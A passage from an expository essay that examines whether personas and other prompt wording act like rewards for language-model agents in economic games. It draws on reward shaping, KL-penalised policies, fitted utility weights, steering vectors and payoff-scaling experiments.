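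Some prompts may nevertheless do what designers want shaping to do. GPT-3.5 once treated 2 points as more than 3, so a clearer account of the payoffs might have changed its move without changing which move was best. Such a prompt would share only the purpose of shaping, because the theorem applies to terms in a reward and does not protect against a misleading sentence. The theorem does apply to the training method of Müller and Kudenko, who use a small model to compare images of a robot's task and convert its judgements into a potential. Because the judgements enter through the formula for F, mistakes in them may reduce the gain in learning speed but leave the best policy unchanged.

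Not every harmless bonus has this form. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defection remains the better choice if cooperating earns an extra half point, since cooperating then brings 3.5 points to defection's 5 against a cooperator, and 0.5 to 1 against a defector. But if defecting against a cooperator brought only 3.2 points, the same bonus would make cooperation the better reply to a cooperator. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* states in its abstract that any change other than one of this form or a positive rescaling of the whole reward can lead to worse policies, unless one assumes more about the environment. A sentence in a prompt that is harmless in one game therefore may not be harmless in another.

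### A starting bias and the choice between equilibria

Potential-based shaping can also be described in a way that seems closer to prompting. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two Q-learning agents. One received the shaping reward, and the other instead began with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in each state s. He proved that the two agents change their estimates by the same amounts if they have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between the estimates within a state, as they do in most common methods.

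The bias in Wiewiora's proof is the same for every action in a state, so without learning it doesn't affect the agent's choice. If an agent begins with equal estimates for cooperating and defecting and adds 4 to both, it is still indifferent. The proof therefore doesn't support treating a prompt as a starting bias that an agent with no update rule never corrects.

The bias can change an untrained agent's move only if it favours a particular action. Suppose an agent begins with an estimate of 4 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, against an opponent who cooperates half the time. It cooperates at first. If it learns, its estimate for cooperating falls towards 1.5. Its estimate for defecting rises towards 3 because it occasionally moves at random, so it switches to defecting. If it never learns, it keeps cooperating.

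Researchers have extended shaping to potentials that depend on the action, but Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the guarantee then holds only if the agent adds the potential back to its learned estimates before it chooses. They also propose a simpler method that pushes the agent's choices towards some advice early in training and then reduces the push to zero, so bad advice doesn't change the best policy. A persona, by contrast, normally stays in the prompt for the whole game.

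With several learners, a guarantee must cover equilibria rather than best policies. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) hold the other agents' policies fixed and apply the telescoping sum to one agent, which shows that the extra reward doesn't change that agent's best replies. The same is true of every agent, so the Nash equilibria don't change either, however many agents receive the extra reward.

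Devlin and Kudenko found that the equilibrium the agents learn can change completely in a small game for two Q-learners. The first agent chooses between a safe path, which leads to a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky path, the agents get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they differ. The safe path and the two ways of matching are all equilibria, but a mismatch isn't, because the first agent could do better by switching to the safe path.

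Without shaping, the agents learned to take the risky path and match 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%. One that favoured a mismatch lowered it to 0%, but the agents then settled on the safe path instead of the mismatch. They settled on the mismatch only with a bonus that was not potential-based, which included 30 points for reaching it. Devlin and Kudenko attribute the results to exploration, since the extra rewards change which actions an agent tries early on and therefore what the other agent experiences.

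Like some changes to rewards, some prompts seem to affect which equilibrium players reach. Calling a coordination game "the let's-get-9 game" can lead players to one equilibrium without altering any payoff. The two prompts in the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues may also have led to different equilibria of the same repeated game, since patient sellers can sustain both high and low prices. But the mechanism differs, because a prompt can change the first move, before there is any exploration to redirect. A prompt that produces cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once also does more than select among equilibria, since mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

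### The prompted model as a reweighted model

Neither an altruism weight nor a potential explains why a model might cooperate in 80% of runs. An agent that always maximises its reward should pick the better move every time, unless the moves are tied. The usual methods for training language models with feedback avoid such all-or-nothing behaviour by penalising the model for departing from its earlier self. They look for the policy π that maximises

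average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π, π₀), measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over answers y drawn from π, using natural logarithms.

As an example, take a model that cooperates 20% of the time and give it 3 points for cooperating and none for defecting, with β = 1.08 to produce round percentages:

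| Cooperation rate | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.24 | 1.26 |
| 80% | 2.40 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.74 | 1.26 |

The best rate is 80%, because beyond it the penalty grows faster than the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the general solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

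The best policy multiplies each action's original probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z, the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, exp(3/1.08) is about 16. The weight of cooperating becomes 0.2 × 16, or 3.2, and the weight of defecting remains 0.8. Dividing both by their sum, 4, gives an 80% chance of cooperating and a 20% chance of defecting.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof that π* is the unique optimal policy. For any policy π, the quantity to maximise equals β log Z − β · KL(π, π*). The first term is the same for all policies. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical.

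Anyone who knows the two policies can run the formula backwards to find the reward:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant

The constant is the same for all answers to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this relation to extract a reward-like signal from a model and its earlier version, then uses that signal to train another model. In that case, at least, a reward had caused the change between the two versions.

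Shenfeld and his co-authors took the further step of putting a prompted model in place of the trained one. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) define the reward of an answer as its log probability with some added context minus its log probability without it. Their context is an expert's worked example for the same task. Applied to games, this gives a definition of a prompt's implied reward:

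implied reward of a move = log(probability with the prompt) − log(probability without it)

If a prompt raises cooperation from 20% to 80%, the implied reward is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for cooperating and log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, for defecting. The difference is 2.77, which is also the logarithm of 16, the factor by which the odds of cooperating rise (from 1:4 to 4:1). In payoff points, the difference is 2.77 times β, by a formula that *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states for any pair of answers. That is 3 points if β is 1.08 and 30 points if β is 10.8, and the right value of β can't be determined from the choices alone.

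To move from trained to prompted models, Shenfeld and colleagues explicitly assume that the prompted model behaves roughly like the best policy under the penalty, which means that it earns close to the maximum reward and stays close to the original model. They tested both conditions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to select the right software tool for a request. It succeeded in 42% of cases without the expert's example and in 100% with it. With the example, its divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples.

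That is decent evidence for worked examples, though it covers one model and one task, and each example came with the same problem the model had to solve. The first condition could be tested only because a tool call is either right or wrong. For "you are a generous person" in a prisoner's dilemma, there is no separate standard for how much reward cooperation should bring, so we cannot test the assumption that the prompted model maximises the implied reward.

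### What the implied reward measures

Korbak and his co-authors prefer to view the reweighting formula as Bayesian updating. The original model supplies the prior probabilities, and the exponentiated reward acts as evidence. The reward therefore acts as a log likelihood, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also explains.

This suggests a modest interpretation of what a prompt does. If the model has one consistent set of probabilities for whole texts, Bayes' rule gives

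probability with the prompt / probability without it = P(prompt | move) / P(prompt)

A difference of 2.77 then means that, under the model's probabilities, the prompt is 16 times as likely to accompany cooperation as defection. A text predictor trained on many stories about generous people would have such probabilities without valuing anyone's payoff, so an implied reward can measure an association between words and moves. Models trained to be assistants may not have consistent probabilities of this kind, so interpreting the difference as a ratio of probabilities is only approximate for them.

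The definition also needs a model "without the prompt", which is hard to supply because an agent can't play a game that nobody has described to it, and every description has some wording. In practice, the implied reward compares two prompts, such as a persona and a neutral description, or a framing as friends and a framing as business rivals. When Manoranjan and Gaikwad removed their personas, they also added an instruction to look for best responses, so a log ratio between those conditions would include the effects of both changes, not just the persona's.

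If a model sometimes makes a move with the prompt but never without it, the log ratio is infinite, and no finite reward can account for the change. Experiments rarely establish a true zero, however. GPT-4 cooperated in none of its 300 prisoner's dilemmas in the business story, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. If the rate was 1% there and 99% among friends, the difference in implied reward is 9.2. The difference is larger if the business rate was lower, and the data put no upper limit on it.

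### Describing a choice and predicting the next one

An implied reward exists for any two policies that give every move a positive probability. If the reward is defined as β times the log ratio of the second policy's probabilities to the first's, the second policy is optimal under a penalty for departing from the first. For example, if adding the sentence "It is cold outside" to a prompt raised cooperation from 20% to 25%, cooperation would have an implied reward of 0.29 relative to defection, with β = 1. That would not be a good reason to conclude that the model prefers to cooperate in cold weather.

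The existence of an implied reward is therefore no evidence that a prompt works like a reward. Korbak and his co-authors make a related complaint about training, that calling the penalised objective reinforcement learning is "just a redescription". *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) includes a similar caveat about its own method. The log-ratio reward changes with the policy during training, so the identity "does not assert maximization of a fixed scalar verifier reward".

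An implied reward becomes informative when someone sets its value in one game and uses it to predict choices in another. If a player expects its opponent to cooperate half the time in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it expects to earn 1.5 points more on average by defecting than by cooperating. If its log-odds of cooperating equal the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting, divided by 1.08, it cooperates 20% of the time without a prompt. A prompt that raises this to 80% could have done so in at least three ways. It may have given the player an altruism weight of 0.6, added a flat bonus of 3 points for cooperating, or triggered a habit of cooperating 80% of the time regardless of the payoffs.

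In a milder prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the explanations disagree:

| Explanation | Cooperation with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Cooperation with payoffs 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 20% | 28% |
| Altruism weight of 0.6 | 80% | 68% |
| Bonus of 3 for cooperating | 80% | 86% |
| Fixed habit | 80% | 80% |

Defecting now earns only 1 point more than cooperating, so cooperation without a prompt rises slightly. But the other player gains only 2 points from cooperation, instead of 3 or 4, so an altruist has less reason to cooperate, while the flat bonus is unchanged. A hundred runs would usually be enough to distinguish a cooperation rate of 68% from one of 86%, but not 80% from 86%. A game in which cooperating meant giving up far more points would distinguish the bonus from the habit.

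The test works only if the researcher keeps the other quantities fixed. Someone who chose a new β for the second game could make the altruism weight fit almost any rate above 50%. The player's expectation about its opponent could also shift and affect its choice, so a careful researcher would state the opponent's move in the prompt. Using more games leaves less room for such adjustments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites earlier findings that behaviour from several tasks narrows down the rewards that could explain it. Researchers have begun to fit utility weights to language models' choices in this way. Rescaling every payoff is a further check, because it should leave the altruism weight unchanged.

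Repeated games complicate the calculation because a move also affects later rounds. In a derivation in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the log ratio for a single move combines its reward with the expected change in the value of the rest of the game:

β log[π*(move)/π₀(move)] = reward + expected value after the move − value before it

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping without discounting, with the value of the remaining game as the potential. If the agent could foresee exactly what would follow each move, these terms would cancel over the whole game, as in the telescoping proof. They don't cancel when the opponent might respond in several ways, because the value the agent expected differs from the value of the situation it ends up in, so the log ratios no longer add up to the total reward.

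A high log ratio for cooperating in an early round may therefore mean that the agent cares about the other player, or only that it fears retaliation. An agent that knows a round is the last has no retaliation to fear. In Sakai and colleagues' games, GPT-5 often defected in the final round, but it cooperated almost throughout with the friendlier programs once the prompt contained its own personality scores. Fear of retaliation cannot explain cooperation in the final round, so the scores must have affected that choice in some other way, whether through the model's values or a habit of playing in character.

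## Can the reward implied by a prompt be recovered from an agent's choices?

A single choice is consistent with many rewards. Suppose an agent cooperates in one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It may have an altruism weight of 0.5, in which case cooperating is better whatever the other player does. It may have a weight of 0.3 and expect the other player to defect. Or it may care only about its own payoff and have misread the table. Economists call this an identification problem, since the choice alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

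An experimenter can rule out some explanations of a player's choices by controlling what the player has to guess. When Ellingsen and colleagues removed the need to predict the other player's choice, the name of the game stopped affecting people's choices. This suggests that the name had changed what people expected of the other player rather than what they valued.

A prompt that describes the other player as a friend could make a model put more weight on that player's payoff, or it could make the model predict that the other player will cooperate. Either change would make the model cooperate more in a stag hunt, but only the first would change the implied reward.

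### Separating values from mistakes

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate what an agent values and how accurately it acts on those values at the same time. Their Preference-Behavior Model gives each outcome the utility

U = { m [(1 − w)X + wY] − q |X − Y| + e E } / 10

X is the agent's total earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is an environmental outcome that the players see but that never adds to their earnings. The altruism weight w means the same as before. The other weights set the importance of money (m), the gap between the players' earnings (q) and the environment (e). q is positive for an agent that dislikes inequality and negative for one that likes it. The absolute values of m, q and e must add up to 1.

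That last condition fixes the scale of the weights. The log-ratio definition of implied reward had no fixed scale because β could take any value. Without a fixed total, the weights would have the same problem, since doubling m, q and e changes nothing if the agent responds half as strongly to differences in utility. Only the ratios between the weights affect its choices, and fixing the total gives one set of weights for each set of ratios.

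Five further parameters describe how the agent turns values into moves. Its precision sets how reliably it picks the move with the highest value, and its discount factor sets how much later rounds count. It may look only at the current round with some probability ω. It may also tend to repeat or avoid its previous move. Finally, it may lapse with probability ε and pick one of its 11 possible moves at random. The chance of a given move is then

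P(move) = (1 − ε) [(1 − ω) P_long(move) + ω P_short(move)] + ε/11

where P_long and P_short are the chances of that move when the agent plans to the end of the game and when it looks only at the current round.

To fit the model, Abels and colleagues calculate the probability that a candidate set of weights and parameters gives to each move the agent made, then multiply these probabilities together. If the agent contributed four tokens and the candidate gives that move a 30% chance, the product includes a factor of 0.3. Candidates with a higher product are more credible. The starting assumptions favour an agent who plans ahead and chooses accurately, so mistakes play a large part in the fitted model only if the choices support them.

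### Why the agent knows its partner's rule

The agents played three games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number was a contribution that returned less to the contributor than they put in but also benefited the partner. In the collective-risk dilemma, it was a contribution towards a shared threshold, and the players risked losing part of what they kept if their joint contribution fell short. In the common-pool resource dilemma, it was the effort they put into extracting a shared resource, and too much extraction lowered the returns and could destroy the stock.

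The prompt stated the partner's rule. Some partners chose the same number every round, some copied the agent's previous choice, and some punished an uncooperative choice for one round. Stating the rule matters because a selfish agent should treat these partners differently.

Take a public goods game in which each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner. Against a fixed partner, a contributed token costs the agent 0.4 and brings nothing later. Against a copying partner it still costs 0.4, but the partner contributes one more token in the next round, which is worth 0.8 to the agent. If money is all that matters and the agent makes no random errors, its contributions should be:

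| Agent | Fixed partner | Copying partner, before the last round | Copying partner, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Selfish, looks only at the current round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altruism weight above 1/3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The threshold is 1/3 because when w is above that value, the 0.8 that the partner gains from a token, weighted by w, exceeds the 0.4 that the agent loses, weighted by 1 − w. An agent that contributes only to a copying partner, and only before the last round, is probably selfish and far-sighted. If the agents did not know the rule, a selfish agent might contribute to a fixed partner in the hope of a response, which would look like altruism.

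Changing the stakes helps to distinguish the explanations further. In the collective-risk dilemma, a selfish agent facing a 90% risk of losing everything it kept should be willing to contribute up to 9 tokens to reach the threshold. If it faces a 10% risk of losing a quarter, the expected loss is only 0.25 tokens and it should contribute nothing. In some versions of the public goods game, contributions harmed the environment, so an agent that cared about its partner should have contributed, while one that cared about the environment should not have.

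Telling the agent its partner's rule does not guarantee that the agent uses it well. An agent that ignores or misunderstands the rule may still appear to have unusual values.

### How closely did the weights match the personas?

Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas for three open models, Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each persona described in words what the agent should care about. Some put all the weight on one concern, and others divided it equally between two or three. In the personas that involved money, the agent was to care about its own, its partner's or both equally. One persona gave the agent nothing to care about, so only 23 had target weights to compare with the estimates.

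They collected up to 1,400 plays for every combination of model, persona and game. They also gave the same agents 15 tests from economics and psychology, and fitted the same utility function to the answers. In these tests, the agents made choices such as how to split tokens with a passive recipient or how much to give to an environmental cause.

The inferred weights followed the targets closely overall. The correlation was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool resource dilemma and 0.83 in the separate tests. But a correlation measures only whether inferred weights rise and fall with the intended ones. It can be high even if the middle values are wrong, as the averages show:

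| Weight | Target | Inferred from games | Inferred from separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism (w) | 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| | 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| Money (m) | 0 | 0.085 | 0.016 |
| | 1/3 | 0.471 | 0.293 |
| | 1/2 | 0.484 | 0.346 |
| | 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |
| Equality (q) | −1 | −0.988 | −0.967 |
| | −1/2 | −0.270 | −0.338 |
| | 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |

An agent told to care only about its partner's money played almost exactly that way. But agents meant to give money a third of the weight played as if it had almost the same importance as it did for agents meant to give it half. These averages combine personas that differ in their other concerns, so individual personas may still have been distinguishable. Even so, a designer could not rely on such wording to reduce an agent's concern for money from a half to a third.

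The separate tests produced different errors. A persona with a target of 1 for money had an inferred weight of only 0.626. Personas with an environmental target of 0 had an average inferred weight of 0.209, compared with 0.029 in the games, so the models apparently kept some concern for the environment in the separate tests even when the persona had none.

The same words could also produce different weights in different games. One persona cared only about the environment, so its target was 1. The average inferred weight was 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma, but only 0.423 in the common-pool resource dilemma. The design of that game may explain part of the drop. The resource grows back up to a maximum, so in some rounds an environmentalist can take a moderate amount for money without doing lasting damage. An agent that does so is still consistent with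 its persona, but its choices suggest a greater weight on money than the persona specifies.

### Do the inferred weights predict new choices?

A flexible model can describe almost any set of choices after the fact, so Abels and colleagues fitted theirs to three quarters of the scenarios in a game and predicted the moves in the remaining quarter. They compared it with a version that fixed the weights at the persona's targets and let only the parameters for mistakes vary. The version with free weights predicted better in all three games and on all six measures of accuracy. Mistakes alone therefore don't explain why the agents departed from their personas.

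The free weights may still reflect a consistent misunderstanding. An agent that underestimates how much its extraction harms the resource will look, in that game, like one that cares less about the environment, and the same error would help predict its other choices in that game. But an error tied to one game's rules should not carry over to another, and the weights mostly did. An agent's weights in one game correlated with its weights in another about as strongly as the persona's targets did, and generally more strongly for equality. The agents seem to have departed from their instructions in similar ways across games.

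Abels and colleagues also used models fitted to one game to predict play in another. They kept the fitted weights and the parameters for mistakes, recalculated the value of each move under the new game's rules, and did no further fitting. Their benchmark was an agent with the persona's target weights that planned perfectly and almost never made a mistake. In most cases the transferred model predicted the agent's actual move at least as often as the benchmark did. The collective-risk dilemma was the best source for predicting the other two games. Transfer worked least well from the common-pool resource dilemma to the public goods game. In that case the transferred model gave the agents' actual moves a higher probability than the benchmark did, but its probabilities matched how often the agents made each move less closely, and it reproduced the outcomes less well.

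This is the kind of test recommended in the previous section, and the results are evidence against the explanation that the agents simply have a habit of picking high or low numbers. A high number means generosity in two of the games and heavy extraction in the third, so a habit learned from one kind of game would fail in the other.

However, the transfer doesn't show that the weights alone predict play, because the parameters for mistakes were transferred too. The benchmark was also easy to beat on some measures because it assumed an agent that almost never errs. Such an agent assigns almost no probability to any move but the best one, so it scores very badly whenever the real agent chooses another move. A stricter comparison would give the target weights the same transferred parameters for mistakes and check whether the inferred weights still predict better.

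All the partners followed fixed rules, and each persona and each game had only one wording. Abels and colleagues also acknowledge that fitting values and mistakes together may not separate them uniquely. For example, an agent might contribute little to a partner that copies it because it is selfish and doesn't plan far ahead, or because it discounts the future more heavily.

### The same model with two sets of values

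The results for agents without a persona cast more serious doubt on whether a model has one set of values to recover. In the separate tests, all three models weighed the recipient's money about equally with their own, but in all three games their altruism weight was close to zero. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games than in the tests.

To check whether this difference affected behaviour, Abels and colleagues used the values fitted to the tests to predict choices in the final round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In every game, each model earned more for itself than those values predicted. Poor planning therefore can't explain the whole difference. Sakai and colleagues found a similar mismatch between models' answers to a personality questionnaire and how they played the prisoner's dilemma.

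Even with an altruism weight near zero, the agents could leave their partners with substantial earnings. In the collective-risk dilemma, a contribution that protects the agent's own tokens also protects the partner's. In the common-pool resource dilemma, restraint can raise the agent's own returns. Someone who looked only at outcomes might have inferred that the models cared about others, though self-interest could explain their choices.

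It is unclear why the two settings differ. The tests have a passive recipient and usually one trade-off at a time, so the generous answer is easy to recognise. The games combine several trade-offs and include a partner who acts. If that explains the difference, a persona's effect in a simple test is weak evidence of its effect in a complicated game, even when both use the same money.

### Estimates from simpler choices

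Two other studies avoid the problem of expectations by using tasks in which expectations should not matter. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models in a version of the dictator game. The model offers another player a share p of a pot of money. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a selfish player should offer nothing, regardless of what it expects the other player to do.

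Most of the models offered close to half. Cook and colleagues explain this by a dislike of unequal outcomes, using the formula

value of an offer = (1 − p) − g · max(1 − 2p, 0) − d · max(2p − 1, 0)

where g measures how much the player dislikes getting more than the other and d how much it dislikes getting less. As long as p is below one half, offering one more percentage point costs the player one point and closes the gap by two. It is worthwhile if g is above 0.5. The estimates of g ranged from about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight models and were 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so its values could not be estimated. For people, the paper puts typical values of the two parameters at about 0.4 and 0.5.

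An altruism weight alone could not produce these even splits. With a fixed pot, a player should keep everything if its weight is below one half and give everything away if it is above. The clustering around half therefore suggests a concern for equality, or at least a preference for the answer that looks fair. Abels and colleagues found hardly any concern for equality in their unprompted models, but they used newer models and choices in which the total amount also varied.

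Expectations about the other player's response seem to have affected the offer even in a game designed to exclude them. When asked to justify offering 40%, Phi 4 mentioned that offers of 40 to 50% are commonly accepted. That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but not here, where a refusal would have given Phi 4 the whole pot. If the explanation reflects how Phi 4 chose, part of its apparent fairness comes from a mistake about the rules.

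The estimates also depended on how the prompt presented the game. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% when advising the player dividing the pot, but offered about 44% when it had to play that role itself. Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade in which a trader can offer a discount to a bank that buys from it. Offers then moved towards zero, and reached it for the two Llama 4 models. The models' written reasoning suggests that this happened partly because the disguised version did not evoke research on the dictator game. Fairness may also matter less in a discount to an institution than in a gift to a person, so a model that changes its offer is not necessarily inconsistent.

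Personas had little effect on most models in this experiment. The choice of demographic profile, out of 60, explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but only 1 to 6% for the other models. The profiles gave a person's job, education and home town but not their values. The personas that Abels and colleagues wrote described little besides values, which probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results.

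A job-search task shows how mistakes can make a preference impossible to estimate. The model plays an unemployed worker who each day receives a benefit and an offer of a job at a fixed wage for life. The lowest wage it accepts should show how patient it is. But nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which no degree of patience can justify, since the worker could earn more by never working. Cook and colleagues describe preferences in this task as more fragile than in the dictator game.

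Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, removed the other player entirely. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks, and to answer with a single letter. Before it answers, a model gives every possible next token a score, and these scores determine the probabilities:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = (score of A − score of B) / temperature

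Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, its score for A is 1.39 higher than its score for B. Economists have to infer such differences from people's choices, but anyone can read them directly from an open model. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster estimated the differences from repeated answers.

Any two tokens have a difference in scores, just as any two policies have an implied reward, so the difference alone is not evidence of a preference. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the scores were consistent. The models ranked investments consistently and nearly always avoided one that was worse in both return and risk. All twelve models were averse to risk, though to different degrees. But the strength of a preference between two investments could change when a clearly inferior third one was added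 to the list. The ranking was thus more reliable than the size of the differences, which a numerical reward would need.

They also fine-tuned an open model on a utility function with a chosen degree of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. Training can evidently set a preference at an intermediate value in this simple task. The personas in the games worked less well at intermediate values, but they had to express those values in words, and the games were much harder.

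### Evidence from inside the models

If a prompt changes what a model values, it should also change the model's internal activity, and producing the same internal change directly should change the model's choices without the prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in an ordinary dictator game, where the recipient cannot respond. They varied one word of the prompt, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The generous version gave away 49.1% of the money on average and the selfish version 22.1%. With no persona, the model gave 46.4%, almost as much as the generous version.

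They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They selected 2,048 features that differed consistently between the two personas. Under the generous prompt, they replaced some features' activity with the activity recorded under the selfish prompt. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points when they did this to the features most active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning, by 1.0 points for features linked to quick judgements, and by 0.6 points for a random selection of the remaining features.

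Features associated with words such as "split", "equal" or "minimal" substantially affected giving, while those associated with positive or negative emotion had little effect. The persona therefore seems to have influenced giving more through ideas about how to divide money than through a kinder or harsher tone.

Next, Zhang and colleagues combined the selected features into one direction and pushed the model's activity along it, with no persona in the prompt. In a trust game, where a player invests money that another player may partly return, average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% of the available money when they pushed towards generosity and fell to 2.8% when they pushed towards selfishness. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game moved in the same directions. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles barely changed, so the push did not simply favour larger numbers.

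After the push towards generosity, the model demanded a larger minimum offer as a responder in the ultimatum game, which doesn't fit an altruism weight. As shown earlier, a player with any altruism weight should accept every positive offer, whereas a player that dislikes inequality may refuse some. In the utility function of Abels and colleagues, an agent that cares equally about its own money and about equality should reject any offer below a third of the pot. The direction that Zhang's team found may therefore represent fairness more than concern for others, even though the word "generous" produced it.

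Zhang and colleagues calculated each amount from the probabilities of the model's next token, so their results cover only its choices. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) measured both a model's choices and the reasons it gave. They had Qwen 2.5 7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas under instructions that encouraged either altruism or self-interest, and calculated the average difference in its internal activity between the two. They then multiplied this difference by a chosen strength and added it to the model's internal activity while it played.

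At a strength of 3, the average gift in the dictator game rose from $15 to $55 out of $100. In the explanations, the word "kind" went from hardly appearing to appearing about once per answer, and "utility" almost vanished. Pushing away from altruism had weaker and less regular effects, and strong pushes even raised the offers in two games. Selfishness may therefore not simply be the reverse of altruism inside this model.

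Cook and colleagues had more success in both directions. They built a similar vector from prompts that asked for either rational or fair behaviour in the currency trade, then applied it in the dictator game. Offers moved considerably towards zero or towards an even split, depending on the vector's sign. Even Gemma 3 shared the money when the vector was applied strongly enough.

The model's words sometimes changed more than its choices, or in the opposite direction. In a game about compensating someone for a loss of $100, Sun and Zhang found that the strongest push towards altruism tripled the altruism rating of the model's answers but raised the payment by only 50%. In a trust game with a partner who had already betrayed the model, a vector for forgiveness made its answers sound more forgiving but reduced the amount it entrusted to the partner. The model wrote about rebuilding confidence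 carefully and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. Ferraz and colleagues found that personas also changed responders' justifications more than their decisions, so a gap between words and choices is not unique to prompts.

These results come from one small model. Sun and Zhang used another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to rate the answers both when they built the vectors and when they tested them. Large pushes also made the answers less coherent. Still, the experiment offers a way to approach the identification problem using the model's internals. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for what the model expects of other players, from situations in which someone else decides. When the model predicted how much another player would give, these vectors changed its predictions more than the vector for its own altruism did.

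The model's own generosity and its expectation of generosity therefore have at least partly different internal traces. Sun and Zhang also found that ordinary instructions to be altruistic shift the model's activity along the altruism vector. Measuring shifts along both kinds of vector for a prompt that only calls the other player a friend could help show whether the word "friend" changes the model's values, its expectations or both.

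## Do units, layout and option order change play when they should not?

Abels and colleagues recovered altruism weights that helped to predict play in new games, but they used only one wording for each persona and each game. A weight that describes what an agent values should stay the same under any change to the prompt that doesn't affect how good the outcomes are relative to one another, such as turning a paragraph into bullet points or listing the moves in the opposite order. If play changes, the weight may reflect the form of the prompt as much as the agent's values.

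Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number is the clearest test, because in theory it should not change play. If a Q-learner's rewards all become ten times as large, its estimates do too, so the action with the highest estimate stays the same. Best replies and Nash equilibria don't change either. A change of units carries no relevant information, whereas a new story or word might.

### Ten thousand games in different units

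*FAIRGAME*, a program for running games between language models, made this test easy to set up. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used it to multiply the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) then ran a much larger version with newer models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*.

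Han and colleagues used a ten-round game framed as a criminal interrogation, in which each player should minimise its penalties. Each player receives 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives none and the cooperator receives 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, so the largest penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000.

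Each agent also received a persona of one line, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish.", and did not learn its partner's. Five commercial models each played against themselves in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. That made 10,000 games, or 200 for each model at each scale. The table gives cooperation as a percentage, averaged over languages and personas. The last column is the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scales:

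| Model | Scale 0.01 | Scale 1 | Scale 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 45.2 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 57.6 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 77.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 80.9 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

Some gap would appear by chance even if scale had no effect, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. For every model, a gap as large as the real one appeared in at most about 0.25% of the shuffles. Repeating the Gemini games at four scales changed cooperation by less than 4 points at each scale.

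Grok and GPT cooperated more as the numbers grew, whereas Gemini and Qwen cooperated less. Averaging all five models partly cancels these opposite shifts, so the gap shrinks to 15.4 points, compared with 24.9 for a typical single model.

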